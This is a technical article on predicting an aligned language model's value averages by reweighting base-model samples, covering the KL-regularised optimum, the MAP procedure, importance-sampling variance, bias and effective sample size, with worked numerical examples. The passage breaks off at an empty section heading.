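# Estimating an aligned model's value averages by reweighting base-model samples: Monte Carlo variance and sample size

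## Predicting an aligned model's values from base-model samples

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Alignment here means a further round of training that shifts this distribution towards responses people prefer, such as more helpful or less harmful ones. The base model is the model before that round. It can be a pretrained model or a chat model that its developer has already aligned once.

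To train a model towards a quality, developers need to measure that quality, usually with a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. This scoring model may be a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, or a classifier that outputs, for example, the log-probability that a text is harmless. The number is the response's value score, written r. A model's value average is the expected value score of its responses over the prompts of interest. These scores have no natural unit, so a harmlessness average of 0.25 is meaningful only when compared with other averages from the same scoring model.

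Developers want to know these averages before training because values conflict. In *MAP*, Wang, Le and colleagues (2025) steered a small model towards helpfulness alone, and its average harmlessness fell from 0.25 to −0.35. In the standard method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers choose a fixed weight for each value and train the model on the weighted sum of the scores. Every set of weights then needs its own training run and its own copy of the model, as Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They instead train a single model that takes the desired trade-off as part of its prompt. Training it took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed for a separate run per trade-off, but the developer still learns the averages only after training. Reweighting estimates them before training, for any set of weights, from responses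 that the base model has already generated.

### The aligned distribution

Reweighting is possible because the usual training objective has a known solution. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

maximise over p:  E_p[R(y)] − β·KL(p‖p0)

In this expression, p0 is the base model's distribution over responses y, p is any candidate for the aligned model, R is the reward, E_p denotes an average under p, and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty for moving away from p0. KL(p‖p0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p(y)/p0(y)). It is zero when p and p0 are the same and grows as p puts more probability on responses that p0 rarely produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

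The penalty is not a technicality. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without it the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is the base distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward. For a single value score, with R = r and λ = 1/β, it is

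p_λ(y) = p0(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z,  where Z = E_p0[exp(λ·r(y))]

This is the aligned distribution, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and λ is the alignment weight. When λ = 0, the distribution is the base model's, and a larger λ moves more probability to high-scoring responses. With several values, λ·r stands for the sum λ1·r1 + … + λm·rm, with one alignment weight per value.

The proof takes three lines. Divide the objective by β and write out the KL term:

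E_p[λ·r(y)] − E_p[log(p(y)/p0(y))]

= −E_p[log( p(y) / (p0(y)·exp(λ·r(y))) )]

= log Z − KL(p‖p_λ)

The last step uses the identity p0(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) = Z·p_λ(y). Since log Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, the maximum is reached only at p = p_λ. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) both give essentially this argument, on the condition that Z is finite, which holds whenever the scores have an upper limit.

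By the same identity, if a trained model p falls short of the best possible objective, the shortfall divided by β equals KL(p‖p_λ), its distance from the ideal distribution p_λ. Some shortfall is normal. Korbak and colleagues note that a given neural network architecture may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training can only approximate it. Reweighting predicts the averages of p_λ, and a trained model will match them only as far as it matches p_λ.

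Other ways of posing the problem lead to the same family of distributions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) maximises the reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence, and the limit determines λ. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) starts from required averages, such as half of all generated texts mentioning a female character. It then looks for the closest distribution to the base model among those that meet the requirement. This distribution also has the exponential form, though only approximately in extreme cases, such as a requirement that every text must meet.

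### From the formula to an estimate

For now, suppose all responses come from one distribution p0, as they would for a single prompt. In practice, samples cover many prompts, which complicates both the weights and the counting of samples.

Putting the formula for p_λ into the definition of an average gives

E_pλ[r] = E_p0[exp(λ·r)·r] / E_p0[exp(λ·r)]

Both averages on the right are averages under the base model, so base-model responses can estimate them. The procedure is short:

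1. Draw n responses from the base model.
2. Score each one, giving r1, …, rn.
3. Give response i the importance weight wi = exp(λ·ri).
4. Compute the reweighted average, Σ wi·ri / Σ wi.

This method is called self-normalised importance sampling, and the n scored responses are the pilot sample. The final expression doesn't contain Z or the probabilities p0(y), so the method works even for a model that the user can query but not inspect. Adding a constant to every score only raises the reweighted average by that constant, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

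Take four responses with scores 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their plain average, the estimate for the base model, is 1. With λ = 1 the weights are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 13.83, and the reweighted average is

(0×1 + 1×2.72 + 1×2.72 + 2×7.39) / 13.83 ≈ 1.46

By this estimate, alignment at λ = 1 would raise the average from 1 to about 1.46. Reweighting the same four responses for λ = 2 gives 1.76. Khalifa and colleagues likewise treat the reweighted average as a function of λ and search for the λ that gives a required value, without generating new text.

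In this example, the reweighted average cannot exceed 2, the best score in the sample, however large λ becomes, even if the base model could occasionally write something better. The estimate also depends increasingly on one response as λ grows, with the top scorer holding 53% of the total weight at λ = 1 and 78% at λ = 2. Faria and Smith (2025) describe the underlying weakness in *Sample, Don't Search*, which considers the same four steps as a way of choosing answers when a model is in use. Independent draws from the base model cannot be steered towards better responses, and the approximation suffers when the base model seldom produces high-reward text.

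The score being averaged can differ from the score in the exponent. For example, a developer can weight responses by helpfulness and average their harmlessness to predict the side effect of training for helpfulness alone. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a similar method to study what happens when a model optimises an imperfect reward. They compute exponential weights from small reward models, then average the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stands in for human judgement. They sample 8,192 base-model responses for each of 128 prompts. They use the weights instead of KL-regularised training and leave the comparison with trained policies for future work.

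### Two divergences, read off the weights

Dividing a weight by Z gives the normalised weight, exp(λ·r(y))/Z. It equals p_λ(y)/p0(y), the factor by which alignment multiplies a response's probability. Its average under the base model is 1. Two common measures of the distance between the aligned and base distributions are simple summaries of the normalised weight.

The KL divergence KL(p_λ‖p0) is the average logarithm of the normalised weight under the aligned distribution. That logarithm is λ·r(y) − log Z, so the divergence equals λ·E_pλ[r] − log Z. The chi-square divergence, χ², is the variance of the normalised weight under the base model, which equals its mean square minus 1.

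If the four responses in the example are the only ones the base model can produce, each with probability one quarter, then 1.46 is the exact aligned average rather than an estimate. Z is 3.46, and the normalised weights are 0.29, 0.79, 0.79 and 2.14. The KL divergence is 1.46 − 1.24 = 0.22 nats, and χ² is 0.47.

KL and χ² are both zero at λ = 0, but they differ in how heavily they count large weights. KL is the average, under the aligned distribution, of the logarithm of the normalised weight, whereas χ² is the average of the normalised weight itself, minus 1. A response that alignment makes a thousand times more likely therefore enters the first average as 6.9 and the second as 999. Yang and colleagues note that empirical alignment papers commonly plot reward against KL. The precision of a reweighted average is tied more closely to χ², through the effective sample size (roughly, the number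 of direct draws from the aligned distribution that the weighted sample is worth), so a modest KL does not guarantee a usable estimate.

### The MAP procedure

MAP (Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette) uses reweighting to choose the alignment weights, λ. The user specifies the desired value averages, and the procedure searches for a λ that would produce them.

The list of targets c1, …, cm is called the "palette". MAP minimizes the KL divergence from the base model over all distributions whose value averages reach the targets. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is an aligned distribution of the form above, with no negative alignment weights.

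They suggest setting targets by quantiles of the base model's own scores, since raw scores have no unit. The 80% quantile is a demanding target for harmlessness, because the average score after alignment would have to reach a level that only the top fifth of base-model responses reached. For a classifier that returns log-probabilities, another option is to set the target at the base average plus log(1.2), which corresponds to a 20% increase in the geometric mean of the probabilities.

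MAP then uses the pilot sample to compute both the quantiles and the reweighted averages in a concave optimisation problem, whose solution is a λ that brings those averages up to the targets. If the search does not converge, MAP treats the palette as infeasible. It can then adjust the targets automatically, for instance by moving them all back towards the base model's averages until a solution exists. The same pilot sample can be used for any number of palettes.

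Once λ is known, there are two ways to align the model, resampling and fine-tuning. In resampling, the base model writes several candidates for each prompt (16 in the main comparisons), and the procedure picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·r). This needs no training, but each answer requires 16 generations, and a pool of 16 only approximates the aligned distribution. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's parameters with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using λ·r as the reward. The fine-tuned network needs only one generation per prompt, but it may not reach p_λ.

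Wang and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,000 responses, each to a separately drawn prompt. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues or, in a second task, from IMDB film reviews. The models were OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama2-7B-chat (2023), both now small and old. They limited responses to 50 tokens (words or word fragments) and sampled each token from the model's 50 most likely options, so p0 in these experiments is the distribution of short texts under that sampling rule.

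The dialogue task had six values:

- humour, from the raw outputs of a humour classifier;
- helpfulness and harmlessness, each from a reward model built on GPT-2;
- diversity, from the proportion of distinct word sequences in a text;
- coherence, from the similarity in meaning between sentences;
- perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, on a log scale with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

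In the film-review task, positive sentiment replaced humour. A typical palette raised the first three values to a chosen quantile and held the other three at their base levels. Limited GPU memory ruled out fine-tuning the larger model, Llama2-7B-chat, so it has only resampling results and no trained version to compare with the ideal distribution.

Wang and colleagues judged "thousands of Monte Carlo samples" to be a large enough pilot sample and cited their standard errors as evidence.

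## The variance of a reweighted average and the effective sample size

The standard error of a plain average of n independent scores is their standard deviation divided by √n. That formula fails for a reweighted average because some responses count far more than others and the divisor, the sum of the weights, varies from one pilot sample to the next.

E0 denotes an average under the base model and Eλ an average under the aligned distribution. The score being averaged is r, whether or not it also appears in the exponent, and its true aligned average is m = Eλ[r]. From here on, w denotes the normalised weight, which averages 1 under the base model.

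### The variance

Let m̂ be the reweighted average. Its error is exactly

m̂ − m = [(1/n)·Σ wi·(ri − m)] / [(1/n)·Σ wi]

The variance follows in four steps:

1. Each term in the numerator averages zero under the base model, since E0[w·(r − m)] = E0[w·r] − m·E0[w] = m − m.
2. The n terms are independent, so the variance of the numerator is E0[w²(r − m)²]/n.
3. The denominator is an average of n weights whose expected value is 1, so it settles at 1 as n grows.
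4. Dividing by something close to 1 leaves the leading part of the variance unchanged.

Therefore, for large n,

Var(m̂) ≈ E0[w²(r − m)²] / n

Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, use this approach and add that the error approaches a normal distribution if E0[w²] and E0[w²r²] are finite. Both are finite whenever the scores, including those in the exponent, are bounded.

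A response adds a lot to the variance only if it has a large weight and a score far from m. A response whose score equals m adds nothing, however large its weight.

The base model in the earlier example can produce only four equally likely responses, with scores 0, 1, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the aligned average is 1.46, and the four values of w²(r − m)² are 0.18, 0.13, 0.13 and 1.32. Their mean is 0.44, so a pilot sample of 2,000 draws would give a standard error of √(0.44/2,000), or about 0.015. Three quarters of the variance comes from the top-scoring response.

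### The bias

A ratio of two averages is usually biased, even when both averages are unbiased. To find the bias, call the numerator above A and the denominator B. When B is close to 1, A/B is roughly A − A·(B − 1). A has expected value zero, so the bias is minus the covariance of A and B:

E[m̂] − m ≈ −E0[w²(r − m)] / n

*Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, derives the same expression using a second-order Taylor expansion.

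The sign of the bias is predictable when r is the only score in the exponent. Squaring exp(λ·r) gives exp(2λ·r), so weighting by w² is equivalent to doubling λ, and E0[w²(r − m)] equals (1 + χ²) times the gap between the aligned average at 2λ and the one at λ. The aligned average never falls as λ rises, so the leading term of the bias is never positive, and the reweighted average tends to underestimate the aligned average of r. In the four-response example, the gap is 1.76 − 1.46 and the bias is −0.44/n. (The 0.44 in the variance is the same by coincidence.) For a score that isn't in the exponent, such as the harmlessness of a model aligned only for helpfulness, the bias can have either sign.

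With 2,000 draws, the bias in the example is −0.0002, which is negligible compared with the standard error of 0.015. Bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias matters less as the sample grows. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the bias can be far from negligible at low or intermediate n.

### Deriving the effective sample size

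Users of importance sampling usually report the effective sample size (ESS) rather than the variance above. The ESS goes back to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and a 1994 paper by Kong, Jun Liu and Wing Hung Wong. Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications use it.

The effective sample size is the number of responses drawn directly from the aligned distribution whose plain average would be as precise as the reweighted average m̂. The plain average of n such draws would have variance σ²/n, where σ² = Eλ[(r − m)²] is the variance of the scores after alignment, so the effective sample size is σ²/Var(m̂).

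To simplify the ratio, use one of the two factors of w to turn the base average into an aligned average, then split the result:

E0[w²(r − m)²] = Eλ[w·(r − m)²]

= Eλ[w]·σ² + Covλ(w, (r − m)²)

The first factor, Eλ[w], equals E0[w²], which is 1 + χ². Now drop the covariance. The variance of m̂ becomes (1 + χ²)·σ²/n, σ² cancels from the ratio, and

ESS = n / (1 + χ²)

Kong's own derivation uses two Taylor expansions. Elvira and colleagues fill in the steps he left out and identify the discarded remainder as Eλ[(w − Eλ[w])·(r − m)²], the covariance above. Kong, Liu and Wong admitted in 1994 that the remainder was not guaranteed to be small. They liked the final formula because it does not involve the score, so one number describes the sample whatever the user wants to average.

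The derivation also compares only variances and ignores the bias of m̂, so it overstates the accuracy of the weighted sample when n is small. It assumes n independent draws from a single distribution, and a pilot sample spread over many prompts meets that assumption only in a particular sense.

For the four responses, χ² is 0.47 and ESS is 4/1.47, or about 2.7. The dropped covariance is −0.14. It is negative because the response with the largest weight scores 2, fairly close to the aligned average of 1.46, while the response furthest from that average has the smallest weight. With the covariance included, the four draws are equivalent to 3.6 direct draws, though this figure comes from a large-sample formula that may be inaccurate for only four draws.

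### The population quantity and its estimate

The formula n/(1 + χ²) describes the base model and the aligned distribution, and computing it requires the true χ². In practice people compute a plug-in estimate from the sampled weights:

ESS = (Σ wi)² / Σ wi²

Any common factor in the weights cancels here, so we can use the raw values exp(λ·r). For the four responses, the weights sum to 13.83 and their squares sum to 70.4, which again gives 13.83²/70.4 ≈ 2.7. The two calculations agree only because the sample and the population are the same four responses. If the four were a sample from a larger set of possible responses, 2.7 would be a poor estimate of the value for that set.

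Elvira and colleagues could not find the step from the population formula to the plug-in estimate in any published article, only in a 2010 blog post by one of them. The step is sound for large samples. Agapiou and colleagues use the law of large numbers to show that the plug-in value approaches n/(1 + χ²) if χ² is finite. In small samples, the plug-in and population values can differ greatly. The plug-in value always lies between 1 and n, while the population value falls below 1 whenever 1 + χ² exceeds n. A sample that contains none of the heavily weighted responses can also have a high plug-in ESS.

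Even with χ² known exactly, the missing covariance remains. Whether it matters depends on the value being averaged.

### A value unrelated to the weights

If r is independent of w under the base model, the ESS formula gives the exact large-sample variance, because E0[w²(r − m)²] equals E0[w²] times σ² and the covariance is zero. This applies to a property that has nothing to do with the weights, such as whether a response has an even number of characters.

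Elvira and colleagues take an example with the same structure from Art Owen's textbook on Monte Carlo methods. It uses weights fixed in advance to average independent quantities that all have variance σ². The weighted average has variance σ²·Σwi²/(Σwi)², which is σ² divided by the plug-in ESS. They call the example far from realistic for importance sampling, where the weights are random and usually depend on the quantity being averaged.

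If a value is independent of the weights, alignment doesn't change its average, so the plain average of the pilot sample estimates it with variance σ²/n. Reweighting only adds variance in this case, but a developer who doesn't know in advance that the average is unaffected has to accept it.

### A constant value

If every response receives the same score c, the reweighted average is c·Σwi/Σwi = c, so it has no error at any sample size, however uneven the weights are. Direct sampling has no error either, so the ratio that defines effective sample size is undefined (0/0). The formula n/(1 + χ²) still gives a value, which can be very small.

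Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the error. If Z were known, one could instead compute (1/n)·Σ wi·ri with the exact normalised weights, which is an unbiased estimator. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, calculates that its mean squared error is χ²/n for a constant score of 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, use the constant as the worst possible function when they prove how many samples this estimator needs. ESS is the same for both estimators, and Elvira and colleagues trace this to its derivation, which assumes Z = 1 and later relaxes the assumption for convenience.

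### A yes/no value that is itself aligned

Now suppose that r is 1 if a response cites a source and 0 if it does not, and that alignment rewards exactly this. The base model cites a source with probability p. At a fixed λ, the aligned probability is

q = p·exp(λ) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

There are only two normalised weights, q/p for responses that cite a source and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for the rest. Putting them into the variance formula gives

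E0[w²(r − q)²] = p·(q/p)²·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·((1 − q)/(1 − p))²·q²

= q²(1 − q)² / (p(1 − p))

so that Var(q̂) ≈ q²(1 − q)² / (n·p(1 − p)), where q̂ is the reweighted average. Direct sampling has variance q(1 − q)/n. The weighted sample is therefore worth n·p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)) direct draws.

When p = 0.1 and q = 0.9 (λ = log 81, or about 4.4), p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are both 0.09, so the estimate is exactly as precise as direct sampling. But 1 + χ² = q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p) = 8.11, so the ESS is about an eighth of the sample size. For a pilot sample of 2,000, the ESS is 247. The standard error for 247 direct draws would be 0.019, but the correct standard error is 0.0067.

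This is because p is the only unknown once λ is fixed. The reweighted average is the formula for q with the sample's share of citing responses in place of p. If that share is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the estimate moves from 0.900 to 0.909, and if it is 0.09, the estimate moves to 0.889. An error in the base rate therefore causes an error of about the same size in the estimate. The citing responses carry nearly all the weight, but they all have the same score, so it doesn't matter which of them the sample contains.

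The result depends on the rate. The table compares ESS with the number of direct draws that would give the same variance, both as multiples of n.

| Base rate p | Aligned rate q | ESS / n | True worth / n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 2.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the base-model sample is nearly three times as informative as direct draws from the aligned distribution would be. ESS cannot reflect this because it never exceeds n. In the third row, ESS is exact because q is one half, so every response lies the same distance from the average and the covariance is zero. In the last row, ESS is too high by a factor of five. Only about 20 responses in a pilot sample of 2,000 would cite a source, and the estimate depends on that count.

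The dropped covariance explains the pattern. The citing responses have the larger weight. When q is above one half, they are also closer to the average, so the covariance is negative and ESS is too low. When q is below one half, they are further from the average, so the covariance is positive and ESS is too high. ESS is also too high when the scores follow a bell curve and alignment raises their average.

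In simulations with normal distributions, Elvira and colleagues find that ESS can be too high or too low. When they estimated the target's mean by sampling from a much wider distribution, large samples gave more accurate estimates than the ESS implied. They take this as a counterexample to the common belief that a low ESS always means importance sampling has failed.

A high ESS indicates only that precision is comparable to direct sampling, which can still be poor for rare events. Elvira and colleagues illustrate this with a target identical to the sampling distribution. All weights are equal and ESS is n, yet the relative error in estimating the probability of a rare event grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If an aligned model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, 2,000 direct draws will usually contain none, and the standard error of the estimated rate is more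 than twice the true rate.

They conclude that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation of the ratio that defines ESS. The examples above support this conclusion for the precision of a particular value average. A developer would use the same weights for every value, but the precision varies from one value to another, so no single ESS can describe the precision of them all.

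### A standard error for each value

The remedy is to estimate the original variance formula with its covariance intact. Replace m with the reweighted average and each expectation with a sample average:

SE(m̂) = √( Σ wi²·(ri − m̂)² ) / Σ wi

The weights can again be the raw values exp(λ·r). Rebeschini gives the equivalent variance estimate in lecture slides for Oxford's statistics department and notes that it is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as n grows. The estimate needs no new samples and takes one line of code for each value.

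For the four responses, the sum under the root is 1×2.14 + 2×7.39×0.21 + 54.6×0.29, or about 21.1. Dividing its square root, 4.59, by 13.83 gives a standard error of 0.33 on the estimate of 1.46. Four responses are far too few for this figure to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for 2,000. For a yes/no value, the formula reduces to q̂(1 − q̂)/√(n·p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of yes responses in the sample.

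Dividing the reweighted variance of a value's scores by the squared standard error gives an effective sample size for that value. For the four responses, this is 0.393/0.110 = 3.6, the same figure that the population formula gave with the covariance restored. Unlike the usual ESS, this effective sample size can exceed n.

Elvira and colleagues propose a different correction, which multiplies each weight by the absolute value of the score before computing ESS. This is awkward for value scores because they have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score raises the corrected ESS for the four responses from 1.8 to 2.6, although the error of the reweighted average does not change. The standard error above also stays the same, because it depends only on differences from m̂.

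Developers often care more about how far alignment moves a value than about where the value ends up. The estimated change is m̂ minus the plain average r̄. Both come from the same pilot sample, so their errors are correlated, and combining the two standard errors as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. Instead compute, for each response,

di = wi·(ri − m̂)/w̄ − (ri − r̄)

where w̄ is the average weight. The standard error of the change is √(Σ di²)/n. With 2,000 draws from the four-response base model it is about 0.009, while treating the errors as independent would give 0.022.

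The same correlation affects comparisons between values. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) proves the large-sample result for several scores at once, which gives a covariance matrix for their averages. The estimated covariance between the averages of two scores r and s is Σ wi²(ri − m̂r)(si − m̂s)/(Σ wi)², where m̂r and m̂s are their reweighted averages. A developer can use these covariances to calculate a standard error for any combination of value averages, such as helpfulness minus harmlessness.

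These standard errors assume that λ was chosen without using the sample. MAP chooses λ from the pilot sample, which adds another source of error. The standard errors are also reliable only if the sample contains the responses that matter to the average. If none of the sampled responses cites a source, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero.

### A bound for bounded scores

Everything so far holds approximately, for large n. Agapiou and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every n. If the score being averaged always lies between −1 and 1, and χ² is finite, then

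|bias of m̂| ≤ 12·(1 + χ²)/n

mean squared error of m̂ ≤ 4·(1 + χ²)/n

For scores between a and b, rescaling changes the second bound to (b − a)²·(1 + χ²)/n and the bias bound to 6·(b − a)·(1 + χ²)/n.

This guarantee is loose. In the example with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, a pilot sample of 2,000 has a root-mean-square error of at most √(8.11/2,000), or 0.064. The large-sample standard error is 0.0067, almost ten times smaller. The bias is at most 0.024 by the bound and about −0.0004 by the leading term.

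The bound is loose here because it covers every score in the range, including the least favourable. A bound that general cannot be much tighter. If a score is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the weights, its reweighted average has a large-sample variance of (1 + χ²)/n, a quarter of the bound. For large n, 4/ESS is an approximate upper limit on the mean squared error for any score between −1 and 1. A developer can reasonably use it as a single figure for all values scored in that range, including ones not yet chosen.

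*Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives a related bound: the large-sample variance is at most δ²(1 + χ²)/n if every score is within δ of the aligned average. This bound can be tighter when the aligned average is near the middle of the score range, since δ is then about half the range.

These limits all depend on the true χ², which the pilot sample can only estimate. They also require scores with known bounds. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the log-probabilities and raw classifier outputs that MAP uses may not have known bounds. A second theorem by Agapiou and colleagues covers unbounded scores and also gives a mean squared error of order 1/n. Its constant involves higher moments of the weights and of the scores, so χ² alone no longer determines the guarantee.

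## How weight variance grows with the alignment weights

The effective sample size, n/(1 + χ²), depends on the alignment weight λ and on how the base model's scores are distributed. One function captures that dependence:

K(λ) = log E0[exp(λ·r)]

K, the logarithm of Z, is the cumulant generating function of the score. Its first derivative K′(λ) is the average score after alignment, and its second derivative K″(λ) is the variance. These relations hold in any exponential family, and Yang and colleagues point out that the aligned distributions for different λ form one.

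### Both divergences from one function

The mean square of the normalised weight, 1 + χ², is E0[exp(2λ·r)]/Z². In terms of K,

1 + χ² = exp(K(2λ) − 2K(λ))

The earlier formula for the KL divergence becomes

KL = λ·K′(λ) − K(λ)

For the four equally likely responses with scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, K(1) is 1.24 and K(2) is 2.87. The difference K(2) − 2K(1) is 0.39, and its exponential is 1.47, the value found earlier.

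The term K(2λ) matters most in practice. The precision of an estimate at λ depends on the distribution the model would have at alignment weight 2λ, where high scores dominate even more. A pilot sample can therefore contain many responses typical of the aligned model but too few of the higher-scoring ones that determine the variance.

KL gives a lower bound on χ². K is convex, so its graph lies above its tangent at λ, and K(2λ) ≥ K(λ) + λ·K′(λ). Subtracting 2K(λ) from both sides and exponentiating gives 1 + χ² ≥ exp(KL), so ESS is at most n·exp(−KL). ESS is therefore a small fraction of n when KL is large, but it can also be small when KL is small. For this reason, Zhang, Midgley and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Efficient and Unbiased Sampling from Boltzmann Distributions via Variance-Tuned Diffusion Models*, tuned their sampler for simulated molecules to minimise the mean square weight instead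 of KL.

### Small alignment weights

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the base model's scores. For small λ, K(λ) is roughly λμ + λ²σ²/2. The terms in μ cancel from K(2λ) − 2K(λ), which leaves

χ² ≈ λ²σ²

and a KL of about half that. The aligned average rises by about λσ², so the shift δ, measured in base standard deviations, is about λσ, and χ² ≈ δ². Moving an average by a tenth of a standard deviation costs about 1% of the sample.

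The shift also limits ESS when λ is large. The change in the average, δσ, equals the covariance between the normalised weight and the score under the base model. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, here √χ² and σ. So χ² is at least δ², and

ESS ≤ n / (1 + δ²)

for every score distribution. A shift of two standard deviations leaves at most a fifth of the sample.

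With several values, the small-λ formula becomes χ² ≈ λᵀΣλ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores under the base model. For two values this is

λ1²σ1² + λ2²σ2² + 2λ1λ2·Cov(r1, r2)

If each of two values alone would give χ² = 0.04, together they give 0.08 if they are uncorrelated, 0.12 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.04 if it is −0.5.

For larger λ, the weight variance depends on the shape of the distribution, above all its upper tail, and not just on its mean and variance.

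### A bell-curve score

If the scores follow a normal distribution, K(λ) = λμ + λ²σ²/2 exactly. Alignment moves the whole bell curve up by λσ² without changing its width, so δ = λσ and

ESS/n = exp(−δ²), KL = δ²/2

A shift of one standard deviation leaves 37% of the sample, a shift of two leaves 1.8%, and a shift of three leaves about one response in 8,000. Solving the KL formula for δ gives δ = √(2·KL). For normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy within a given KL budget can raise the average by more than this.

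For the aligned score's own average, ESS is too high by a factor of 1 + δ². In the variance formula, the factor w² acts like a doubled λ and centres the bell curve δσ above the aligned average m. The mean squared distance from m is then σ² + δ²σ², so

Var(m̂) ≈ exp(δ²)·(1 + δ²)·σ²/n

At δ = 1, a pilot sample of 2,000 has an ESS of 736 but is only as precise as 368 direct draws. At δ = 2, the ESS is 37 and the sample is only as precise as 7 direct draws. Even these figures assume a large sample. At δ = 2, the variance depends on responses around four standard deviations above the mean. These occur about once in 30,000 draws, so most pilot samples of 2,000 contain none.

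### Yes/no and other bounded scores

For a yes/no score, χ² equals δ² exactly, so ESS is as high as the shift allows. If the base model cites a source with probability p and alignment rewards citing, 1 + χ² rises with λ but levels off at 1/p, where the citing responses share all the weight equally. With p = 0.1, the ESS of a pilot sample of 2,000 falls no lower than about 200, however strong the alignment. The same limit applies to any score that reaches its maximum with probability p.

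Few scores have so many ties at the top, but any score with known limits has a finite χ². Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that if scores lie between −B and B, the normalised weight lies between exp(−2λB) and exp(2λB). The variance obeys a tighter limit. For a range of width R, the least favourable score takes only its two extreme values, which gives

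1 + χ² ≤ cosh²(λR/2), where cosh(x) = (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2

If the score is a probability, R is 1. The ESS is then at least 42% of n at λ = 2, whatever the distribution, but this lower bound falls to 1% of n at λ = 6.

### An exponential upper tail

Suppose the score r has a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with the probability of a score above t proportional to exp(−a·t) for large t. The unnormalised weight exp(λ·r) exceeds v when r exceeds log(v)/λ, which has probability proportional to v^(−a/λ) for large v. The weights therefore have a power-law tail with tail index k = λ/a.

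A power law with tail index k has a finite variance only if k < 1/2 and a finite mean only if k < 1. Once λ reaches a/2, the variance of the weights is infinite. The aligned distribution still exists and the reweighted average still converges to the right value, but its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and n/(1 + χ²) is zero. Once λ reaches a, Z is also infinite and the aligned distribution no longer exists.

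If the scores are exponential throughout, and not only in the tail, K(λ) = −log(1 − λ/a). The shift is δ = λ/(a − λ), and

ESS/n = 1 − δ²

for shifts below one, and zero from there on. The KL divergence at δ = 1 is only 0.31 nats. A bell-curve score with that KL would keep 54% of the sample.

This table compares ESS/n for the three distributions at the same shift. The last column shows how much a bell-curve sample is actually worth for estimating the average of the aligned score itself.

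| Shift δ | Yes/no: ESS/n | Bell curve: ESS/n | Exponential: ESS/n | Bell curve: true worth/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00001 |

A yes/no score can shift by δ standard deviations only if its base rate is below 1/(1 + δ²), so the bottom row requires a base rate under 10%. The shape of the score's distribution has little effect on the ESS at a shift of half a standard deviation, but at one standard deviation the ESS can be half the sample or zero, depending on the shape.

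### Heavier tails

If the score r has an upper tail heavier than any exponential, such as a power law in r itself, then for every positive λ, E0[exp(λ·r)] is infinite and no aligned distribution exists.

This follows from the training objective. Suppose we move a small share ε of the probability to responses that score above a high level t. The average score rises by about ε·t, and the KL divergence rises by at most ε·log(1/P0(r > t)), where P0 is the probability under the base model. With an exponential tail, this bound is about ε·a·t, so the move raises the objective at every t once λ exceeds a. With a power-law tail, the bound grows only with log t. For any positive λ, the move then raises the objective once t is high enough, and raises it further as t increases, so the objective has no maximum.

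Real models produce texts of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so the number of possible responses is finite, some response has the highest score, and Z is finite. This helps little if Z depends mainly on responses too rare to appear in any sample. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) also cites a safety concern from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who argued in 2024 that a KL penalty cannot remove the effect of reward-model errors, which dominate among the highest scores, especially when the tails are heavy.

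### The shape of real reward scores

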